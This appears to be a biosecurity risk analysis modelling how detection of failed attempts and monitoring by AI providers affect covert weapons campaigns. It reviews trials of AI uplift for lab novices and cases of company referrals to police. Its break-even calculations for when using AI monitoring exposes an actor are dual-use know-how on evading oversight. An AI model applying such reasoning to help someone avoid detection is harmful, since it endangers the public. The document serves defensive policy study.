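Fear of detection can also prevent attempts. The IAEA expects safeguards to deter states through the risk of early detection, but calls the size of this effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

A deterred actor responds to the risk he believes he faces, which may differ from the real one. The table shows how the outcome changes with an actor's belief about *d* if he tolerates a total risk of 20%, the true *d* is 5%, and *p* is 10%.

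| What the actor thinks *d* is | Failures he is willing to risk | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 | 57% |
| 5% | 4 | 32% |
| 10% | 2 | 19% |

If he comes to believe that *d* is 10% instead of 5%, his chance of success falls from 32% to 19%, even though the authorities are no better at catching him. If *d* really doubles to 10% but he doesn't notice, he still makes up to four attempts and his chance falls only to 30%. So for cautious actors, a visible improvement in detection may matter much more than a hidden one of the same size.

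The opposite holds for an actor who never gives up. Doubling the true *d* lowers his chance of success from 69% to 53%, and changing his beliefs has no effect. Actors behave this way if interdiction would do nothing worse to them than end the campaign. In the value equation, *L* is then zero and the gain from one more attempt is *pB* − *k*, which doesn't depend on the risk of interdiction, so they keep trying however high that risk is. People who expect to die in an attack may be close to this case, but even they may have something to lose if arrest would also prevent a simpler attack they could have carried out instead.

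#### Evidence from ordinary crime

Most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews this research and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, states this more strongly, but it summarises an earlier essay by Nagin, so it isn't independent support. A 2024 paper on perceptual deterrence from the consultancy NSI ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. It also notes that people's estimates of risk often affect how frequently they break rules.

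This ranking doesn't follow from the value equation. *d* and *L* appear only as a product in the gain from one attempt, so doubling either has the same effect on the decision to go on. If people respond more strongly to certainty, they must weigh the two differently from the model's risk-neutral actor. Raising *d* also has a benefit that doesn't depend on psychology, because it stops some of the people it fails to deter.

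Better detection deters people only if they learn of it. According to *Arrested Development*, a study of how people perceive the risk of arrest, deterrence theory crucially assumes both that people weigh costs and benefits as they perceive them and that their perceptions bear some relation to the actual risk. The study suggests that perceptions of risk may partly be intuitive judgments influenced by well-known mental shortcuts.

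It is uncertain how far these findings apply to weapons campaigns. Burglars can learn from their own arrests and those of people they know, but hardly anyone has personal experience of how authorities respond to a failed weapons attempt. The plotter who called off the Brooklyn Bridge attack did so after police visibly increased surveillance there, which is consistent with perceived risk deterring attackers, but this is a single case.

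#### How an actor's estimate changes after failures

An actor with no other information may judge the risk by what has happened to him so far. Suppose he starts out thinking *d* is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. Each failure without interdiction makes the lower figure seem more likely, so his average estimate falls from 10.5% to 3.0% after ten such failures, just as the average *d* of the surviving actors did in the mixed population.

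This can make a campaign attractive even when a single attempt isn't. With the girl's stakes and these beliefs, one attempt has an expected loss of about 1.5 points, but continuing until she succeeds or is interdicted has an expected gain of about 15. The campaign will probably end soon if *d* is high, but if it is low, she can make many attempts and will very likely succeed. If she looked only one attempt ahead, she would wrongly decide not to start, because each unnoticed failure makes the next attempt look better.

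An actor's estimate of the risk may fall while the true risk rises. When authorities act on the third linked trace, not having been caught after ten failures is weak evidence of safety, because authorities may already have two traces. With the girl's stakes and a *p* of 10%, actors who understand this stop after ten failed attempts. About 61% of them succeed, authorities interdict 15%, and 24% give up. Actors who assume nobody is watching because they haven't been caught keep going, and 73% of them succeed while authorities interdict the other 27%.

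## Whether AI reduces the number of failed attempts

An actor who fails less often leaves fewer traces for authorities to link. AI could therefore lower the risk of being caught, but only if it prevents failed attempts. The best hands-on evidence of whether it does comes from a trial of harmless laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the eight-week trial of 153 novices that METR describes, which ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes it in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology.

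The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had safety training but no technical instruction, and could make as many attempts as they liked at five tasks:

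- pipetting, or measuring small volumes of liquid
- cell culture, or keeping cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, or joining pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring an amount of RNA

The main test was whether participants completed the core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The table gives the results for each task, and its last two columns cover only the people who succeeded.

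| Task | Successes, AI (of 77) | Successes, internet (of 76) | Median attempts to succeed, AI | Median attempts to succeed, internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | 5 | 8 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 3 | 4 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Hong and colleagues report fewer attempts in the AI group for only one task, cell culture. They found no significant difference for the other tasks, including pipetting, despite the gap between five and eight attempts.

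The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside experts and forecasters also overestimated the completion rates, predicting 12% and 27%.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore lower the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it, though the statistical model estimates a probability of about 86% that AI raises it.

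### How many failures AI prevented

In cell culture, half the AI group had succeeded after about 31 days and half the internet group after about 45. The AI group took about six days less on average, counting participants who never succeeded as taking the full length of the trial.

For the typical successful participant, the difference is one failed attempt. If that means two failures instead of three, and each failure carries an illustrative 5% chance of interdiction, the total chance of interdiction falls from about 14% to 10%. The six days matter much less, reducing it by only about half a percentage point at the illustrative background hazard of 0.3 a year used earlier.

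The typical number of failures may not have fallen from three to two. Staff judged each submitted sample separately, and success in cell culture took three good samples in a row. If each sample counted as an attempt, three is the lowest possible count, and the typical successful AI user had no failures. The groups differ by one failure either way.

Pipetting shows a larger difference, of three failures, but it matters least for exposure. Participants were measuring out a coloured dye, so a mistake would waste a little liquid and produce nothing that anyone outside the room would notice. An analyst who applied the same *d* to every failure in the trial would wrongly count preventing these mistakes as a reduction in exposure.

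### Why counting only successful people misleads

The attempt counts leave out everyone who never succeeded. For cloning, they cover 26 of 153 people. The medians would be the same whether the other 127 made many attempts or none.

A higher success rate doesn't show that there were fewer failed attempts. Participants could try as often as they liked, so AI could have raised the success rate by improving each attempt or by getting people to make more attempts. The table compares these possibilities using made-up numbers.

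| Case | People who succeed | Failures per person | Average attempts by those who succeed | Total failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 tries, *p* = 10% | 41% | 3.7 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| Up to 5 tries, *p* = 16% | 58% | 3.1 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Up to 8 tries, *p* = 10% | 57% | 5.1 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Up to 5 tries, *p* = 20% | 67% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

The success rate in both the second and third rows is about 1.4 times that in the first, close to the trial's pooled estimate. Compared with the first row, failures per person are about a sixth lower in the second row but more than a third higher in the third. A risk analyst couldn't tell from the success rates alone whether AI had lowered or raised exposure.

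Counting attempts only among people who succeed can also hide a large improvement. Between the first row and the last, *p* doubles, but the average number of attempts by those who succeed falls only from 2.8 to 2.6, because everyone counted succeeded within five tries, whatever *p* is.

The median number of attempts among people who succeed can rise even when AI reduces the total number of failures. Suppose that without AI, 20 people out of 100 succeed on their second attempt and the other 80 give up after ten failures. With AI, the same 20 succeed on their second attempt, another 30 succeed on their sixth, and the remaining 50 fail ten times. The median rises from two attempts to six, but total failures drop from 820 to 670.

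Two other figures would be more useful. If *p* is constant and the same for everyone, dividing all failures by all successes estimates (1 − *p*)/*p*, however long people keep trying. The average number of failures per participant, including those who never succeed, is closer to what an analyst needs to estimate exposure.

Hong and colleagues split the trial's four later tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each step except the last one in cloning. More people in the AI group made and submitted a cloning product, but fewer submitted a correct one, so AI seems to have increased the number of people who tried and failed. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how AI could help people start a task without helping them finish it.

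### Requests for materials

In the cloning task, participants had to request materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group submitted its first request sooner than the internet group, but reached a correct request at a similar rate. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials.

A wrong request in the trial alerted nobody, but a real actor would be placing an order with a supplier. A single order can start an investigation, as it did in Khalid Aldawsari's case. If AI helps an actor order sooner but no more accurately, the actor may have to order again, which gives suppliers another chance to notice. AI could therefore shorten a campaign while making it more likely to be detected.

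Even the number of requests that the trial counted as correct overstates how well people had planned. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, reconstructed what the AI group did from their notebooks and conversations. Of the 60 people who requested materials for cloning, 56 included the right ones, but many had asked for several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 of the 60 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

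So 31 people were still making attempts that had no chance of success when they gave up or ran out of time. These failures are the easiest for better AI to prevent, because the mistake is in the plan and could be found before any physical work starts. If all 60 people had used a workable plan and succeeded as often as the 29 who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been more skilled at the physical work.

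Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, because the models frequently gave wrong advice. But their figures cover only the AI group, and the internet group may have made just as many planning mistakes, so the figures don't show whether AI caused more of these mistakes than it prevented.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak go further, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on lab inexperience to stop attackers. Both analyses come from SecureBio and share an author, so they are not independent. Still, the notebook evidence weakens the case for treating the trial's low success rates as a limit on what novices could do with better advice.

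The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which is its largest gap for estimating exposure. Participants worked in a stocked laboratory where failure was expected. A covert actor would first have to find the space, equipment and supplies, and could fail or attract attention at each stage. The trial also kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. It therefore can't show whether AI would reduce failures in acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory or linking the tasks together.

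### Better answers on a computer

Unlike the laboratory trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which studied work done entirely on computers, found a large effect. The researchers gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked either with AI or without it throughout. The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier comes from this study (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

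When accuracy starts low, a fourfold rise in accuracy cuts errors by much less than a factor of four. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts average accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so errors fell from 95% to 83% of answers, or by about an eighth. (These accuracy figures give a ratio of 3.4, which is below the headline figure but within its interval.)

If people could keep answering until they were right, and each answer had the same independent chance of being right, the expected number of wrong answers would fall much further, from 19 to about five. But people who misunderstand a problem tend to repeat the mistake. Many participants in the laboratory trial were still using an unworkable plan on their last attempt.

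Fewer wrong answers also don't necessarily mean fewer physical failures. An attempt succeeds only if the plan is workable and is carried out correctly. Suppose AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 20% to 80%, while the chance of carrying it out correctly stays at 10%. The chance of success quadruples, from 2% to 8%, but 92% of attempts still fail, compared with 98% before. An actor who stops after one success or five attempts would expect about 3.9 failures, down from 4.7.

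Novices must also recognise good advice. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were discarding correct answers, asking poor questions or both. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what had gone wrong. Neither heavier use of AI nor more uploads predicted success in cell culture, so it's unclear how much this held novices back.

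### What newer models can do

The models in both studies are now well over a year old. In a post for METR, one of the laboratory trial's senior researchers reports that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and recommends new trials about every six months. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. These improvements are good reason to expect fewer planning failures today than in 2025.

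The UK's AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects than Active Site found. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. The institute also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were much more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. Better troubleshooting should especially reduce repeated failures, but a feasible protocol is only a plan, and the reported figures don't include how many attempts people needed.

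*ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which AI corrected errors before the physical experiments. A model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. The first versions often contained errors that made the software reject them, but these failures happened on a computer and used up no materials. When the researchers showed the model each error message, it consistently fixed the problem in one try. Once the software accepted the instructions, all three physical experiments worked.

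Three successes are weak evidence of a high success rate, since a process that works half the time would succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight. The robot also removed the need for most of the manual skill that novices lack. The experiment does support the value of checking repeatedly. The success rate was higher than in the benchmark's purely simulated tests, and the researchers suspect this was because the model did not always check its work in the simulated tests, even though it had the software to do so.

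Such checks catch only the errors they test for. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), for example, tests how well models plan cloning experiments by running their plans through a simulator, which stops at the first error that would block the work. Correcting that error does not show whether the later steps would have succeeded. The simulator also can't reproduce all the variation in materials and handling, and the benchmark does not measure whether models improve results in a real laboratory.

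After a failure, an actor has to work out what happened and then decide what to change. Current models seem much better at the first. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next experiment. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

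These scores may understate how useful the agents would be. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, and another choice might sometimes have worked as well. The agents also often showed that they had the necessary knowledge after a one-sentence hint, so a person who knew what to ask might get much better advice, though a novice is less likely to know this.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a test of the first skill that consists of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI built it because tests based on published figures may not cover the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday lab work. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but models still fall short on some of the work.

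Most of these newer results concern plans, interpretations and decisions, except for the three robot experiments and the AI Security Institute's finding that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Together, the results make it more likely than the 2025 trial suggests that current AI prevents failures, but they don't measure how many. An analyst who needs a number today should treat the trial as a dated starting point and use a wide range that extends towards larger reductions in failures.

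### How AI could increase failures

AI may also cause failures. A confident but wrong plan may lead a novice to make an attempt they might never have begun if they had found nothing useful on the internet. After the attempt fails, a convincing but wrong explanation can lead to another attempt that has no chance either, and may keep the actor from giving up on the approach.

People seem to notice bad advice eventually. In the laboratory trial, AI users' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the unworkable final attempts show that people can lose confidence in a source without finding its mistakes.

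Scale AI, which ran the computer-based study with SecureBio, suggests deliberately giving plausible but incorrect answers to high-risk questions. It argues that these may deter people better than refusals, because people can easily recognise a refusal and look elsewhere. Such answers would lower *p* and add failures, each of which could lead to interdiction. They would also mislead any legitimate researcher whose question looked dangerous, and a failed experiment can injure people. Scale AI's results don't show whether the method would work, and it would depend on actors not checking the answers against another source.

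AI could also increase failures by bringing in people who would otherwise never have started. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people can now obtain enough specialist knowledge to attempt misuse. The laboratory trial is consistent with this, since a larger proportion of the AI group started tasks. But its participants were paid volunteers, so the trial can't show whether AI would lead anyone to begin a weapons campaign.

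A few newcomers could cancel out a large fall in failures. Suppose ten actors each have a *p* of 10%, *d* is 5%, and each continues until success or interdiction. Together they fail about 62 times. If AI raises their *p* to 20%, they fail about 33 times. But if AI also brings in three novices whose *p* is only 5% even with its help, they add about 29 failures, which brings the total back to about 62.

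The authorities would then see as many failures as before, but the original ten actors would account for only about half of them and be harder to catch. Investigators might also spend much of their time on the three newcomers. The authorities therefore couldn't conclude from a steady number of reported failures that AI had left exposure unchanged, or from a low number that fewer people were trying.

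## AI services as a source of detection

AI can also directly increase an actor's risk of being caught, because an actor who asks a company's AI service for help tells that company something about the work. The company behind the girl's cooking assistant, for example, could give her away by phoning her father to say that someone in the house keeps asking about burnt sponge cake. A request for help may expose a campaign before the actor has bought anything or made an attempt.

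### From a request to an arrest

With hosted AI, the model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can screen what users ask. A request leads to interdiction in roughly five steps:

1. An automated classifier, a program that looks for signs of misuse, flags the request.
2. An employee reviews the conversation, and perhaps others from the same account.
3. The company closes the account.
4. The company refers the case to the police or another authority.
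5. The authority investigates and stops the campaign.

A company may close an account without referring the case, or refer it and leave the account open. Detection, as defined here, occurs only when the company refers the case, even if it noticed suspicious activity earlier.

According to the technology site Gizmodo, when users seem to be planning to harm others, OpenAI's system flags their conversations for human reviewers, who can report a user to law enforcement if they judge the threat to be imminent. This requirement is less suited to a weapons campaign than to a threat to kill a named person this month, because an actor asking why an experiment failed may be a year away from hurting anyone.

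As with the chain from a failed attempt to interdiction, the chance that every step succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier has a 90% chance of flagging an actor's requests, a reviewer takes them seriously half the time, the company refers one in five of those cases, and the authorities act in time on half the referrals. The chance of interdiction through the service is then only 4.5%, despite the classifier's 90% detection rate.

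### Refusing help and alerting the authorities

A refusal denies the actor the service's help, but it doesn't alert the authorities, and the actor can carry on without AI. With a *p* of 10% and a *d* of 5%, an actor with no limit on attempts still has a 69% chance of success after a refusal, the same as if he had never asked. A referral to the authorities can end the campaign, even if the service has already given him useful answers.

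Companies often announce refusal and detection measures together. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises a post that OpenAI published on 30 October 2026. According to the post, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. Both changes are partial refusals. The post also reports more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, which is a figure for detection.

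Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It also gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many referrals concerned weapons. The total comes to about two referrals a day, far fewer than the nearly 90 potential threats a day that the FBI documented in the mid-2000s. OpenAI is due to start publishing regular reports in early 2027.

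A test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, gives some evidence of how often AI services notice dangerous requests. In spring 2026, its investigators used four leading services while posing as people planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the prompts triggered safeguards in every case, such as refusing the request, removing information or suspending the account.

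All four services reacted, which is encouraging but weak evidence. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that GAO ran the test once on each service. If services reacted to only half of such users, all four would still react one time in 16. The result also shows only that each service's safeguards reacted to something in the session, which is easier than catching every dangerous request. GAO's examples of safeguards don't include a report to the authorities, so the test is evidence about the first step and perhaps the third, but not the fourth.

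### Cases of threats and violence

The clearest case of a referral leading to an arrest involves threats, not weapons development. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026), OpenAI flagged conversations in which a man repeatedly threatened to kill his former girlfriend. The case was referred to the FBI, and the man was then arrested. Investigators compared the chats with messages he had sent her.

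This case was close to ideal for a reviewer. The user stated his intention, identified the victim and gave a deadline, and the messages to the victim supplied separate evidence. Few requests for technical help would contain any of this.

AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* describes another case, in which OpenAI's tools flagged a user's descriptions of gun violence. The company considered reporting the user but decided against it. The user later became the suspect in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The news site Particle News reports that victims' families have filed seven lawsuits, that OpenAI says it has since strengthened its referral rules, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly.

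OpenAI also did not notify the authorities when it banned accounts that had asked about biological weapons, according to CybersecAsia, a security news site. Experts in biology and counterterrorism later judged some of the chatbot's answers accurate enough to use in a mass-casualty attack. This is the worst combination for a defender, because the users got some help and the authorities did not find out about them.

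Chat records can also serve as evidence after the authorities have found a suspect some other way. Particle News describes a double murder case in Tampa, Florida, in which prosecutors quoted the suspect's ChatGPT conversations in charging documents. In a weapons case, such records could help investigators meet the legal test for a search or an arrest, which is the sixth link in the chain from a failed attempt to interdiction. If they raised the chance of getting through that link from 50% to 75%, *d* would rise from 5% to 7.5%, even if the service had flagged nothing.

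#### Plots that involved chatbots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI (*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, 2026). It bases its analysis on twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. In one recent case, police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack.

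These cases show that people planning violence use chatbots, but not how often this leads to their detection. Police may learn of a plot from a chat, or learn of the chat only when they search a suspect's phone. Details of the Montreal case were still secret when ICCT published its analysis, so the teenager's use of AI may or may not have led police to him. Any count of known plots also leaves out users who went unnoticed and never carried out an attack.

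ICCT cites a Cambridge University project in which researchers interviewed Boko Haram militants, who said they often use AI chatbots. Frequent use by an active armed group suggests that the risk of being caught through an AI service can be low. But Boko Haram already fights the authorities openly, so it has much less to lose from being reported to them than a secret laboratory would.

### Anthropic's cases of biological research

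Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of how a company detects possible biological misuse. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five case studies of biological research that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists, and the company says it does "not assert that they intended harm."

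In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a naturally occurring virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, the company investigated because the subject and the institution together seemed worrying.

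The investigators found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. They banned the accounts and shared their findings with government authorities and other AI companies, but the operator regained access within days and the research continued. Nobody has shown that this was a weapons campaign, but if it was, it was detected without being stopped.

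The other cases show how much depends on what a classifier is for:

- A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on a virus that could cause a pandemic. Safeguards kept this work off the stronger models, and Anthropic estimates that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help.
- Another user drafted a complete grant application with a much stronger model in about an hour. The classifier allowed it, because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus.
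- Two researchers worked on toxins with possible medical uses, and the classifier mostly did not intervene. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge new compounds.

In one of the toxin cases, the researcher also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write quarterly progress reports for a national research programme. Anthropic argues that users inadvertently disclose secrets this way, giving AI companies information about real-world threats that even governments lack. A progress report can show who is paying for the work and what comes next, while a failed experiment might show only that something went wrong.

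A provider can also connect weak signals that would mean little separately. In one military procurement case, Anthropic found that each of the user's requests looked ordinary by itself. A company that holds all the requests from an account can spot a pattern more easily than two police forces that each hold half the complaints about a building. Companies can extend this advantage by sharing their findings with each other.

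#### What the cases do not establish

Volz, in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, describes the cases as "several potential plots" and reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. An analyst who counted all five as foiled weapons campaigns would be claiming more than the company does.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. It could establish this without knowing the users' purpose. Police usually need more than a breach of a company's rules to search or arrest someone.

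Authorities might not stop the work even if they were certain of its purpose. Some of the scientists worked for state-supported programmes, and a government that sponsors secret weapons research will not raid its own laboratory. Foreign authorities may respond with diplomacy or sanctions instead, which can take longer than the next attempt.

### Limits on detection through AI services

#### Legitimate users

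Far more people ask about dangerous biology for good reasons than for bad ones. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Most of the research was harmless even among users connected with the institutions that worried the company most.

A made-up example shows how this affects referrals. Suppose a million people a year ask legitimate questions that touch on dangerous biology, and ten actors are running real campaigns. A classifier flags nine of the ten actors and 1% of the legitimate users, which is 10,000 people. The table compares two ways of reviewing the flagged cases.

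| Reviewers' approach | Real campaigns referred | Innocent people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: they clear 99% of innocent users | 6 | 100 |
| Ready to refer: they clear 90% of innocent users | 8 | 1,000 |

Referring two more real campaigns means referring another 900 false leads. In Kaplan's queue model, far fewer false leads noticeably reduced interdiction, although each took three months to dismiss. Many referrals would take much less time, but a police officer may find it hard to check a scientist's explanation of an unusual experiment.

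What users say about their intent doesn't reliably show who is trying to develop a weapon. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence with ChatGPT because of the news, out of fear or anger, or for fiction. Anthropic says that users who openly state a harmful purpose when asking about weapons are often not very sophisticated. Some researchers may not even know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

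Services that look for open threats may therefore catch mostly weak actors, which would add to the bias in the public record.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted user programmes, which check who someone is before giving access. That would move much of the work from judging conversations to judging people and institutions. It would spare approved scientists many false alarms, but could shut out researchers without a well-known employer. It also wouldn't resolve how to handle a credible institution whose government has a secret purpose.

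#### Privacy and the duty to report

Reviewers can find dangerous conversations only by reading private ones, many of them from people who have done nothing wrong. AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Violence-Reporting-Failures-May-2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns internally about the company's failures to alert police when users described violent plans. According to Particle News, other employees warned that more referrals would harm privacy.

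CybersecAsia reports that no US federal statute requires AI companies to report plans that could threaten public safety or questions about making weapons. Whether a company makes a referral therefore depends largely on its own policy, which can change after a scandal or a lawsuit, as OpenAI's did. Analysts can't assume that the chance of a referral is the same across companies or from year to year.

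A legal duty to report would make referrals more consistent, but it might also make companies report too much. If a company faces a penalty for missing a real case and none for referring an innocent person, it will tend to refer whenever it is unsure. Investigators would then have to check the false leads.

When someone runs a model outside a provider's service, the provider has no record of that use and so cannot detect it.

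### When using AI reveals more than it hides

Using AI lowers the overall risk of being caught only if the failures it prevents would have attracted more attention than its use does.

With no limit on attempts, a *d* of 5% and no background hazard, an actor whose *p* is 10% has a 69% chance of success. If AI raises *p* to 20% and using it doesn't add to his risk of detection, his chance rises to 83%, as before.

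Now suppose that using the service carries a one-off chance *e* of interdiction before the first attempt. He can succeed only if he escapes that risk, so

chance of success = (1 − *e*) × 83%

If *e* is 17%, this comes to 83% × 0.83, or about 69%. The service prevents almost half the failures, but the actor is no more likely to succeed than he was without it.

A refusal combined with a referral leaves him worse off than if he had never asked:

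| | Use of the service reveals nothing | 17% chance of interdiction through the service |
|---|---|---|
| The service helps (*p* = 20%) | 83% | 69% |
| The service refuses (*p* = 10%) | 69% | 57% |

The break-even value of *e* depends on how much the failures would have revealed. The next table repeats the calculation for other illustrative values of *d*.

| *d* | Success without AI (*p* = 10%) | Success with AI that reveals nothing (*p* = 20%) | One-off chance of interdiction that cancels the gain |
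|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 96% | 5% |
| 5% | 69% | 83% | 17% |
| 50% | 18% | 33% | 45% |

When failures almost never expose an actor, preventing them does little to keep the actor hidden, and even a 5% chance of interdiction through the service outweighs that benefit. When a failure has a 50% chance of exposing the actor (*d* = 50%), preventing failures helps the actor so much that the service would have to expose nearly half of all such users to offset it.

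A one-off chance of 17% would be hard to reach, because four of the five steps would each have to succeed about 64% of the time. The fifth, account closure, is not needed for a referral. With the 4.5% from the earlier example, the actor's chance of success is 80%, so the service still helps him far more than it exposes him. Nobody has published the figures needed to estimate *e* for a real service. A count of referrals doesn't show how many dangerous users the company missed or how many referrals led to action.

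The risk may also recur, because an actor who uses AI for troubleshooting returns to the service after each failure and gives the provider another chance to notice. Doubling *p* from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds that an attempt succeeds by 2.25, so the gain disappears if *d* also rises by a factor of 2.25, from 5% to about 11%. An extra 6.6% chance of interdiction after each failure would cause that rise. Repeated use also gives the provider more activity to link, so the extra chance may start lower and rise with each visit.

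An actor who believes that *e* is above 17% may never ask the service for help, because using it looks worse to him than working without it. The company would then have no request to refer, even though its monitoring had denied him the uplift. A low number of referrals could therefore mean that monitoring deters people, that it misses them, or that few are trying.

For an actor who can make at most five attempts, the same rise in *p* lowers the chance of interdiction only from 14% to 11%, but raises the chance of success from 37% to 62%. A 4% chance of interdiction through the AI service is enough to offset the lower risk of being caught, but offsetting the higher chance of success takes about 40%. Between those two figures, AI makes this actor more likely to be caught and also more likely to succeed.

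## Dividing AI's effect between technical success and lower exposure

Lower exposure does not help an actor who can make only one attempt, but it is the only thing that helps an actor who can make unlimited attempts. For actors between these extremes, an analyst needs a way to divide AI's effect on campaign success into a technical part and an exposure part.

### Removing detection from the calculation

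One method is to calculate AI's effect twice. The analyst works out how much AI raises the chance of campaign success at the real value of *d*, then repeats the calculation with *d* set to zero, so that failures use up attempts but never lead to interdiction. The gain that remains without detection is the technical part, and the rest is due to exposure:

exposure part = gain with detection − gain without detection

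Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises *p* from 10% to 20%, that *d* is 5% and that there is no background hazard. With five attempts, AI raises the chance of success from 37.5% to 62.2%. If failures carried no risk, AI would raise it from 41.0% to 67.2%. The table gives the gains in percentage points for several attempt budgets, with the last column calculated from unrounded figures.

| Attempts the actor can make | Gain with detection | Gain without detection (technical part) | Exposure part |
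|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 24.7 | 26.3 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 24.1 | −0.7 |
| 20 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 13.9 |
| No limit | 14.4 | 0 | 14.4 |

With one attempt, detection makes no difference. With 20 attempts, about a third of the gain from AI comes from lower exposure. With unlimited attempts, all of it does, because an actor who never gives up and can't be detected eventually succeeds with or without AI.

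### Why detection can reduce the value of AI

With five attempts, AI lowers the number of interdictions from 144 to 111 per 1,000 campaigns, yet the exposure part is negative because interdictions prevent more successes when actors use AI. Most of the campaigns that authorities stop would have failed anyway. Of the 144 stopped campaigns that didn't use AI, only 35 would have succeeded within five attempts, compared with 50 of the 111 that did.

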